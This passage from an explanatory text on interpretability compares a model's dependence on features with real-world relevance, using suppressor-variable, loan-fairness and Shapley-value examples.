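Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs and comparing the outputs, which is also how the query search finds S. They estimate that, for ten continuous features and a model whose output changes no faster than its input, about 20,000 evaluations will detect more than 90 per cent of real sensitivities without any false alarms. Testing is much simpler with binary inputs, because two evaluations, before and after a flip, show whether one input matters on one example, and 1,024 evaluations cover every combination of ten inputs.

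### Relevance to the model and relevance in the world

Every measure so far except Kohavi and John's describes the model, so it cannot establish that a feature is related to the outcome itself. For example, the lipstick detector that Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested depended heavily on people's eyes, but this doesn't show that eyes are related to whether someone is wearing lipstick.

A small relevant set can be a sign that a model has learned nothing useful. Kohavi and John describe a method that looks for the smallest set of features that determines every label in the training data. If the data are medical records that include social security numbers, the method will choose the social security number alone, because no two patients share one. A network that memorised diagnoses by number would depend on very few inputs but be useless for new patients.

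The two kinds of relevance can diverge sharply for a suppressor variable, which has no correlation with the outcome but improves predictions by removing unwanted variation from another variable. Suppose a network takes the total weight of a full crate and the weight of the empty crate as inputs, and subtracts the second from the first to determine whether the goods weigh more than 20 kilograms. If people choose crates without regard to the goods, the weight of the empty crate carries no information about the weight of the goods. But both inputs are in S, because the network can't correct the total without the crate's weight.

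The crate's weight is irrelevant by the older definition, which considers features one at a time, but strongly relevant by Kohavi and John's. It doesn't cause the goods to be heavy, though. If someone moved the same goods to a heavier crate, both inputs would rise by the same amount and the network's output would stay the same. A query that raises only the crate's weight describes a different situation, in which the goods are lighter. So flipping an input may affect the network's output differently from changing the thing that the input measures.

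The same gap matters for fairness. A loan model might approve every applicant from one district and reject every applicant from another, where both districts have the same number of applicants. A protected group makes up 90 per cent of applicants in the first district and 10 per cent in the second. The truth table has two rows, and S contains only the district. The model never uses group membership, but it approves 90 per cent of the group's members and 10 per cent of everyone else.

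Shapley values can reveal this pattern, but only if we fill in missing values in a way that respects correlations. For an approved member of the group, filling them in independently gives the district a score of 0.5 and group membership a score of 0. Filling them in from applicants who match the known values gives the district 0.3 and group membership 0.2. The second method detects the association but, as with body mass index in the mortality example, it can't show what the model uses.

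A protected attribute in S doesn't prove that a model is unfair, either. If an entrance test underestimates one group's ability by ten points and a model adds them back, group membership is a suppressor variable. Removing it would make the model less accurate for the group that the test already disadvantages. To find out whether a model treats groups differently, one has to compare its approval and error rates across groups of real applicants. This requires recording each applicant's group, even if the model doesn't use it as an input.
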